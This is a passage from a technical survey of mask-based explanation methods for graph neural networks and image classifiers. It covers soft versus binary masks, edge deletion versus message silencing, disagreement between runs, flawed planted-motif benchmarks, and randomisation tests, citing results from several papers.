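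The temperature therefore decides how binary the samples are. With t = 0 and a temperature of 1, the setting that Yao and Zhao use, m equals u, so only 20% of draws fall within 0.1 of either end. At a temperature of 0.1, 89% do. But the slope of m with respect to t is m(1 − m)/τ. At that temperature, it is 2.5 when m is 0.5 and only about 0.002 when m is 0.9998, so most draws contribute almost no gradient and a few contribute a large one.

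At low temperatures, the average loss approaches the average over real binary masks, which was GNNExplainer's original objective. In the one-edge example, the average confidence then goes to 0 whatever the probability, so the false optimum disappears. This guarantee applies to the average over many masks, not to the single mask the user sees. Suppose a model needs at least one of ten edges, and the search keeps each with probability 0.4. At least one edge survives in 99.4% of draws, but a threshold of 0.5 removes all ten. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in GNNs that produce their own explanations. Most of these GNNs train on sampled masks but use soft masks without sampling at inference.

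A straight-through estimator rounds the mask before every run of the network, so the network only runs on real graphs, but it computes slopes as if there were no rounding. In the one-edge example, a stored value of 0.6 rounds to 1, where raising m would lower the confidence at a rate of 4, so the search reduces the value. Once the value falls below 0.5, it rounds to 0, where the slope has the opposite sign, and the search raises it again. The search keeps switching between two graphs that both have a confidence of 0, but it never produces a false success.

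The straight-through gradient is not guaranteed to point towards a better binary mask. *Beyond Edge Deletion* (2026) uses it, but says that it is biased and that the paper's convergence proofs apply only to the soft problem. *ATEX-CF* (2026) uses it to add edges as well as delete them, then drops the least important changes one at a time, checking after each that the prediction still differs from the original.

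### Testing binary candidates

That last step can replace the threshold. *MPGE* (Sarvmaili, 2026) uses the soft mask only to rank the edges. To find a deletion that changes a molecule's label, the program deletes the lowest-ranked edge, then the lowest two, and so on up to eight edges or 35% of the total, whichever is smaller. It returns the first graph on which the GCN's label changes, or reports a failure if there is none.

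The table compares this scan with a threshold of 0.5 applied to the same masks. Each figure is the share of 72 cases (24 molecules × three trained networks per dataset) in which the label changed. The last column shows the results of the scan on a random ranking.

| Dataset | Learned mask, threshold 0.5 | Learned ranking, scan | Random ranking, scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 16.7% | 54.2% | 26.4% |
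| Mutagenicity | 9.7% | 63.9% | 19.4% |
| AIDS | 1.4% | 6.9% | 1.4% |
| COX2_MD | 0.0% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| BBBP | 15.3% | 65.3% | 11.1% |

On MUTAG and Mutagenicity, a random ranking with a scan did better than a learned mask with a threshold. A threshold can fail because a mask with every entry at 0.6 may change the label, but rounding restores every edge and therefore the original prediction. The scan also gets several attempts, but this cannot fully explain its advantage, because the random ranking got the same number of attempts and did much worse than the learned ranking. The soft masks contained useful information about the order of the edges, and the threshold discarded much of it.

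The conversion can also distort comparisons between methods. CF², which also learns soft masks, changed the label in 2.8% of the BBBP cases with its own conversion and in 63.9% with the scan. MPGE changed it in 65.3%, so almost all of the apparent difference between the two methods came from how they turned the mask into a graph.

When the scan succeeds, the result holds for the returned graph, because the program has run the model on it. The scan finds the smallest success along only one ranking, so a smaller set of edges might also work. Even if the scan fails, a suitable deletion might still exist.

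For preservation, Sarvmaili scans in the other direction, keeping the top edge, then the top two, until the network again predicts the original label with at least 80% of its original confidence. The scan always succeeds because the last candidate is the full graph. However, the network met the same requirement with no edges at all in 49% to 92% of cases, depending on the dataset, because it still had every atom's features. So when a one-edge mask passes the test, that edge may be irrelevant.

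Yao and Zhao avoid the ranking where they can. They study graphs with several types of link, such as shared authors and citations between papers, and ask which types the prediction depends on. Ten types have only 1,024 subsets, and trying them all takes about ten seconds. On their three main datasets, deleting whole types changed the prediction in only 18%, 34% and 17% of cases. For each of the other cases, the program reports that deleting whole types did not change the prediction. On one dataset, deleting some subset of types changed the prediction in 18% of cases, but deleting all of them did so in only 14%. Deleting more types can therefore have less effect, which is another reason a scan along a single ranking can miss a solution.

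Within the types it has found, their program restores deleted edges one at a time as long as the prediction stays changed. If it finishes within its budget, no single edge that remains deleted can be restored without undoing that change. On graphs small enough for an exhaustive search, the program deleted the fewest edges possible in 85% of cases and one more than necessary in the rest. The checks take 1.5 to 6 minutes for a whole run, compared with 2 to 5 seconds for soft-mask methods.

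### What removing an edge means

Even with a binary mask, the test result can depend on how a program removes the masked-out messages. Suppose Ana receives messages of 6, 3 and 3 from Ben, Cho and Dev, and the network averages them to get 4. It predicts basketball whenever the average is above 3. The mask keeps only Ben's link. If the program deletes the other two links, the average is 6 and the network still predicts basketball. If the program leaves those links in place but sets their messages to zero, the average is (6 + 0 + 0)/3 = 2 and the network no longer predicts basketball.

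In *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) prove that zeroing an edge's message and deleting the edge always give the same output if every layer meets two conditions. Adding a zero message must not change the combined message, and the factor applied to each message must not depend on which other edges exist. The nodes then get the same values after the first layer, so they send the same messages in the second, and so on to the output. GIN meets both conditions because it adds messages up. Averaging violates the first. GCN violates the second because its factors depend on the number of neighbours. Networks that divide a fixed amount of attention among neighbours also violate the second.

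Their experiments show that the difference matters in trained networks. Edges were ranked with integrated gradients, once for deletion and once for silencing. Both rankings were then scored under each operation by how much the model's raw score fell as the top edges were removed. In nine of 11 combinations of dataset and network, using GCN and the attention network GATv2, each ranking did better under the operation it was built for. On GIN, the two operations gave the same results up to rounding error, as the theorem predicts.

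They also took fixed rankings from GNNExplainer and changed only the operation used to score them. The scores differed clearly in seven of the 11 combinations. This matters for how people read learned masks. PyTorch Geometric's mask multiplies messages after the network has computed its factors, so an entry of 0 silences a link rather than deleting it. Someone who takes that entry to mean "the model would predict the same without this link" is assuming something about deletion that the search didn't test.

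Recent papers use "deletion" both for removing an edge and for silencing its message. Sarvmaili removes edges and recomputes the GCN's normalization factors, which is actual deletion. Yao and Zhao silence an edge by setting its contribution to zero and keeping the attention shares from the full graph. They state this, and readers could not reproduce their results otherwise. Neither operation is correct in general, because deletion suits asking what the model would predict if a friendship had never existed, while silencing suits asking whether the model used a particular message.

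Di Mauro and colleagues also recommend reporting which output was measured, because the choice can reverse a result. On the house-and-ring data, GNNExplainer's rankings for GCN scored higher under silencing than under deletion when the output was the raw score, but lower when it was the probability. One should also say whether removing a link blocks messages in both directions or only one.

The minimum check on a learned mask is to run the original model on the binary mask shown to the user and report the result along with how edges were removed. For Ana, the report would be that the network still predicts basketball when the links to Cho and Dev are deleted and the average is recomputed, but not when their messages are silenced. Running the model on the graph with no edges also shows whether the kept edges were needed at all. These checks add only a few runs to the hundreds of updates used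 to learn the mask. If the binary mask fails, the soft mask's low loss does not justify showing the mask as an explanation.

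## Several valid masks, repeated runs and known answers

Two runs of gradient descent on the same input can return different binary masks that both preserve the prediction. In the photograph with two robins, for example, either bird is enough, so disagreement between runs doesn't prove that either run failed. A mask may also be faithful even if it misses the part of the input a researcher expected, because the model may have learned to use a different part.

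An input can have many correct masks. Suppose a classifier outputs "robin" whenever at least two of four parts are visible: head, breast, wing and tail. Each of the six possible pairs is then a smallest sufficient set. The usual measure of agreement between two masks is their overlap, the number of parts in both divided by the number in at least one. If two runs each return a random pair, their average overlap is only 0.39, although every mask is correct. Averaging many such masks would give each part a value of about 0.5, which would not show that two parts are enough.

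### How often photographs have several sufficient regions

In *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020), Shitole, Li and colleagues divided each photograph into a 7 by 7 grid and searched for multiple minimal sufficient explanations. These are sets of patches that give at least 90% of the classifier's original confidence and contain no smaller set that does so. The 49 patches allow about 560 trillion binary masks, so the researchers used beam search, starting from the patches that a heatmap ranks highest.

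About 80% of the photographs had a sufficient set of at most ten patches, a fifth of the image. At that size, I-GOS and Grad-CAM, a coarse heatmap method, found sufficient regions for only about 50% of the photographs. I-GOS optimises deletion, so this comparison puts it at a disadvantage. The table shows how many photographs had between two and five clearly different sufficient sets.

| Search method | Sets share no patches | Sets share at most one patch |
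|---|---|---|
| All combinations of ten preselected patches | 11% | 13% |
| Beam search keeping 3 sets | 13% | 26% |
| Beam search keeping 15 sets | 18% | 31% |

Wider searches found more sets, so the true shares may be higher. The paper also reports averages of about two sets per photograph when the sets share no patches and five when they share one. The first average conflicts with the paper's breakdown, in which 79% of photographs have one set and 15% have two, for an average of about 1.2. The search found only one set for most photographs at this resolution, so we can't assume that two conflicting masks are both valid.

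Shitole and colleagues display up to three sufficient sets in a structured attention graph. Below each set, the graph shows what remains after deleting one patch, then another, and the classifier's confidence after each deletion. A branch stops once the confidence falls below 40%.

In a test of these graphs, 60 students compared two copies of each of ten photographs, with different parts covered, and guessed which copy the classifier would label more confidently. Students who had the graphs got 8.6 answers right on average. Those who had a single heatmap averaged 5.4 with I-GOS and 5.3 with Grad-CAM, barely above the 5 expected from guessing.

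Showing several sufficient sets was only one reason for the improvement. The graphs also give the classifier's confidence on partly covered images, which is close to what students were asked about. Students could also click on an answer to highlight related parts of the graph. In a follow-up with 40 more students, scores were significantly lower without the highlighting or without the levels that show deleted patches. According to *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers*, the study used photographs with multiple explanations, and students took about 70% longer with the graphs than with heatmaps.

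### Finding the cause of a disagreement

Two runs can also disagree because one search stopped at a poor mask, or because the search is sensitive to a change in the input that should not matter. Comparing the losses and the binary masks helps distinguish these causes.

If one run ends with a clearly higher loss than the other, it missed a better mask. For example, it may keep only the robin's head while the other run keeps the head and breast. If the two losses are about equal and both binary masks preserve the prediction with the same replacement, both masks are valid sufficient sets. If the losses are about equal but only one binary mask preserves the prediction, the conversion to a binary mask caused the other's failure. A better mask may still exist when the losses are equal, because every run may have stopped at an equally poor one. More restarts, or an exhaustive search over a few large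 regions, can help check for this.

If the prediction stays the same with nothing kept, as it did for many of Sarvmaili's molecules, passing the sufficiency test is little evidence for either mask. If it changes, one can remove the parts that the first mask kept and check whether the classifier still makes the original prediction. If it does, the remaining parts must contain another sufficient set. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* gives the example of a school bus that the classifier recognised both from a small patch and from the picture without that patch.

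To test for sensitivity to irrelevant changes, one can alter the input slightly, for example by adding a link between two distant people in the friendship graph, and learn a new mask. If the new mask is different, the next step is to apply the old one to the altered graph:

- If the old mask still preserves the prediction at about the same loss as the new one, the change only moved the search from one valid answer to another.
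- If the old mask has a clearly lower loss than the new one, the change led the search to a poor minimum.
- If the old mask no longer preserves the prediction, the new link matters to the model, even if a person would consider it irrelevant, and a faithful explanation may need to change.

This test needs a baseline, because the mask may change just as much when one repeats the search on the original graph.

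### Measured agreement between runs

In *GNNX-BENCH*, Kosan, Verma and colleagues (2023) ran GNNExplainer on the same trained GCN with three random seeds and compared the ten highest-ranked edges. They also compared GNNExplainer's edges for the GCN with its edges for three other types of GNN. The table's overlap for random choices is an estimate for two random sets of ten edges in an average-sized graph. RCExplainer trains one network to explain many graphs.

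| Dataset | Average edges per graph | Random choices | GNNExplainer, different seeds | GNNExplainer, different GNNs | RCExplainer, different seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 16 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| MUTAG | 20 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| Mutagenicity | 31 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| NCI1 | 32 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.79 |
| Proteins | 73 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| IMDB-B | 97 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.73 |

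GNNExplainer's explanations overlapped across repeated runs more than chance would predict, but less than RCExplainer's did. Its high overlap on the AIDS dataset is largely due to the small graphs, where any two sets of ten edges have many in common.

Kosan and colleagues attribute the differences between seeds to the non-convex loss. The average quality of the explanations hardly changed between runs, so they conclude that many graphs have several explanations of similar quality. Consistent with this, they also found that removing an explanation from the graph rarely changed the prediction, and that a GNN retrained on graphs without the explanations often still predicted well (though the retrained network is a different model).

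But a stable average does not show that both masks for a given graph are valid, because two runs can fail on different graphs and still have the same average. The fixed size of ten edges may also exaggerate the disagreement. If a prediction depends on only four edges, the other six in the mask hardly matter and can easily change from run to run.

GNNExplainer's edges changed about as much with a new seed as with a new type of GNN. Random variation in its search may be hiding real differences between the networks. On Proteins, the overlap between RCExplainer's edges was 0.88 across seeds but only about 0.40 across types of GNN, which suggests that different GNNs rely on different edges.

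In *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment*, Zhao and colleagues (2023) ran GNNExplainer five times and compared the top six edges between pairs of runs. On average, 4.39 edges on Tree-Grid and 4.78 on Mutag appeared in only one of the two lists, so about two of the six edges changed between runs. They then added a loss term that keeps the network's internal representations of the masked graph close to those of the original. With the most consistent version of this term, the averages fell to 2.13 and 3.85. AUC against the known answers also rose, from 0.862 to 0.925 on Tree-Grid and from 0.749 to 0.793 on Mutag.

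This supports the view that too many masks score equally well under a loss based only on the output. But stopping early may have caused some of the disagreement. Zhao and colleagues ran 100 updates with Adam at a learning rate of 0.01, which typically moves an entry from 0.50 to no more than about 0.73. Entries with weak or changing slopes could have kept much of their random starting order.

Trędowicz and colleagues compared image masks from five seeds. When the target was the class probability, masks from different seeds had an average overlap of 0.62 for a vision transformer and 0.60 for a convolutional network. The average overlap between the two networks' masks was only 0.13, so the choice of network affected the masks much more than the seed did.

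They describe this as stability across random initialisations, but their algorithm always starts from the same uniform mask. The seed changes only the random distractors, blur and other image alterations. The experiment therefore does not show whether different starting masks would lead to different minima. This matters most for photographs with several similar objects, such as a basket of strawberries, where their method tends to keep one object or a few. Runs that share a starting mask may all keep the same strawberry even if another would do just as well.

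### Explaining an explanation

*Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* studies GNNs that produce an edge mask as part of each prediction. Applying the mask to the graph and running the same network again may produce a different mask. The paper attributes this to the first mask scaling the messages between nodes, which changes the node representations from which the network computes its edge scores. The cause cannot be a poor local minimum in a search for each input's mask, because these networks learn to score edges during training and do no such search.

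On an artificial dataset with known motifs, the scores changed mainly for edges outside the motifs. The paper's hypothesis is that the network attaches a stable signal to some edges, while the scores of the rest depend on their surroundings. A stronger size penalty made the scores of motif edges depend on their surroundings too. At the strongest penalty, the network's accuracy fell from its usual 95–97% to 81%.

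The paper uses these changes to correct the first mask:

new score = max(0, (1 − η · change in score) · first score)

where η sets the strength of the correction. With η = 1, an edge whose score goes from 0.80 to 0.30 gets a new score of 0.40, while one that goes from 0.70 to 0.65 gets 0.67 and now ranks higher. The correction improved the explanations in the paper's tests and added about 4–6% to the computing time.

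These results concern only GNNs built to explain themselves, but a similar check could help with masks learned for a fixed model. If a binary mask keeps a minimal sufficient set, the masked input contains no other sufficient set, so a second search with the same replacement should return the same parts. For instance, if the first mask keeps only the left robin, the right one is already hidden from the second search. If the second search returns something else, either the first mask kept more parts than necessary or the second search failed.

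### When the planted answer is wrong

GNNExplainer did well on datasets with planted motifs, but these tests assume that the network uses the whole motif. Faber and co-authors described three problems with this assumption in 2021, and *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises them.

The network may not use the motif at all. To distinguish rings from houses, for example, it can detect only houses and predict "ring" whenever it finds none. In *DT+GNN* (2022), which builds GNNs from decision trees so that people can read their rules, the network learned to recognize houses and treated rings as "not houses", so only the explanations for houses were correct.

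*Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (Longa, Azzolin and colleagues, 2022) found signs of the same behaviour in ordinary GNNs. One task was to distinguish graphs with both a house motif and a grid motif from graphs with only one. For graphs with both, the masks that matched the motifs best also tended to preserve the prediction. For graphs with only one, masks that matched the motif usually preserved the prediction poorly, and the masks that preserved it well included part of the background.

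A second problem is redundant evidence, where part of the motif is enough for the correct prediction. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* found that a square or a triangle led to the correct prediction nearly as reliably as the full house. In Longa and colleagues' grid task, a single square could identify the 3 by 3 grid because the background contained no squares. Suppose a network uses only the three triangle edges of a six-edge house. A faithful mask that ranks these edges first and the rest of the graph at random has an expected AUC of 0.75 against the full house, while a less faithful mask that marks the whole house scores 1.

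An input may also contain two complete motifs, either of which is enough. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) points out that comparing an explanation with only one of several correct answers can make a good explanation look weak.

The third problem is that a trivial rule may find the motif. If the motif always surrounds the node being explained, marking that node's nearest neighbours can score well without using the network. So can personalised PageRank, which runs a random walk that keeps returning to its starting node and ranks nodes by how often the walk visits them.

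Even when a network is accurate, the planted answer may not be enough to reproduce its prediction. Longa and colleagues trained networks to sort graphs by whether they contained one, two, or more than two star-shaped motifs. The networks were at least 95% accurate on the training graphs, but when they received only the stars, every network chose "more than two", whatever the number of stars. A mask that keeps exactly the expected answer could therefore fail a sufficiency test. This does not show that the networks ignored the stars in complete graphs, because the isolated stars were unlike the training graphs.

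Zhao and colleagues trained a network to rely partly on the background. In their dataset, the motif determines the label, but each motif appeared on its own type of background 80% of the time. The network was 99.4% accurate on similar graphs but only 76.5% accurate when the background no longer indicated the label. PGExplainer's AUC against the motif was 0.748 for this network and 0.711 for one trained without the bias. A reader could not tell from these scores alone that the biased network relied less on the motif.

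With the added loss term, the AUC was 0.795 for the unbiased network and 0.266 for the biased one. This difference reveals the bias but may exaggerate it. A network that used only the background would have classified about a third of the unbiased graphs correctly, so the biased network must still have relied considerably on the motifs.

### Better benchmarks and random edges

Faber and co-authors proposed three artificial benchmarks to avoid these problems. One is the infection task, which He and colleagues also used. Longa and colleagues simplified it to three labels: infected, one or two steps from an infected node, and further away. For a node one or two steps away, any path of that length from an infected node is a correct explanation, so they compared each mask with every such path and kept the best score. For a node further away, the correct explanation is every path of up to two links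 leading to it, because the network has to rule out infection along all of them. But a network could predict "further away" by default, so the expected explanation rests on an assumption about how the network works.

Planted answers can still be useful for comparing methods. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) found a strong correlation on three datasets between how well explanations matched the planted answers and how they scored on sufficiency and necessity for the prediction. This correlation is across methods, so it does not show that the planted answer is right for every prediction.

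Explanations can be tested without planted answers by comparing them with random edges. In *Probing GNN Explainers*, Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2021) tested explanation methods on nine real datasets. They made small changes to a node's features and links, then compared the network's output on each version with its output when given only the parts that the explanation keeps. They defined an explanation's unfaithfulness as the average difference across the original node and its altered copies. Random edges did about as well on this measure as the leading explanation methods, and sometimes better.

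Their theory does not explain when an explanation should beat random edges. They prove that

unfaithfulness ≤ γ · (1 + K)/K · (size of the change in the node's representation)

where K is the number of versions of the node and γ depends on the network's weights. The change in representation is the one that results from leaving out everything the explanation marks as unimportant. The bound is small when this change is small, whether gradient descent or a random draw produced the mask. It is also only an upper limit, so a mask with a larger bound may still be the more faithful one.

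An explanation method can tie with random edges without having failed. If the classifier needs any two of four parts, a random pair is as good as a learned one. If a prediction depends mainly on the node's own features, nearly any set of edges preserves it. To find out whether a method has learned anything about the edges, researchers need cases where random sets usually fail. In Sarvmaili's tests, which were closer to this, the learned rankings clearly beat random ones.

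Longa and colleagues tested 12 explanation methods on eight types of GNN, but their rankings do not measure how often a method beats random edges. The results varied greatly with the task. GIN was the hardest network to explain in graph classification, but in node classification GNNExplainer's explanations of GIN had the best fidelity score, which measures how well an explanation preserves the prediction. The overall ranking uses only the best-scoring class for each combination of network and method, which makes the results look better when a network has learned to recognise just one class.

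### Randomising the weights

Another test that needs no known answer is to replace the model's trained weights with random ones and learn the mask again. If the mask hardly changes, it probably reflects the image rather than what the model learned. A method that traces the edges of objects would fail this test, even if its maps looked convincing.

Trędowicz and colleagues randomised every weight and compared the masks for 100 photographs before and after. The correlation averaged 0.278 and the overlap 0.042. Both are far below the correlation of about 0.84 and overlap of about 0.6 that they found between runs with different seeds for a class probability, so variation between runs is unlikely to explain the change.

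The correlation is similar to the 0.266 between two different trained networks, although the overlap was higher in that comparison, at 0.127. Some of the remaining similarity may come from the photographs or the method. For example, random crops remove the borders of an image more often than its centre, which could favour central pixels with any network.

Randomising all the weights at once is an easy test to pass. A random classifier may give nearly the same probabilities for every image, so almost any mask would preserve its output and the size penalty would largely determine the result. Randomising one layer at a time would be a harder test, because it would show whether the mask changes when the model loses only part of what it learned.

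Passing the test shows that a mask depends on the model's weights, but not that it marks the parts of the input the model relied on. Suppose a faithful binary mask changes when the weights change. The opposite mask, which keeps exactly the parts the first one removes, changes just as much and has the same correlation between its versions before and after the weight change, but it marks the wrong parts. Adversarial masks can also pass easily, because they exploit the responses of one particular trained network.
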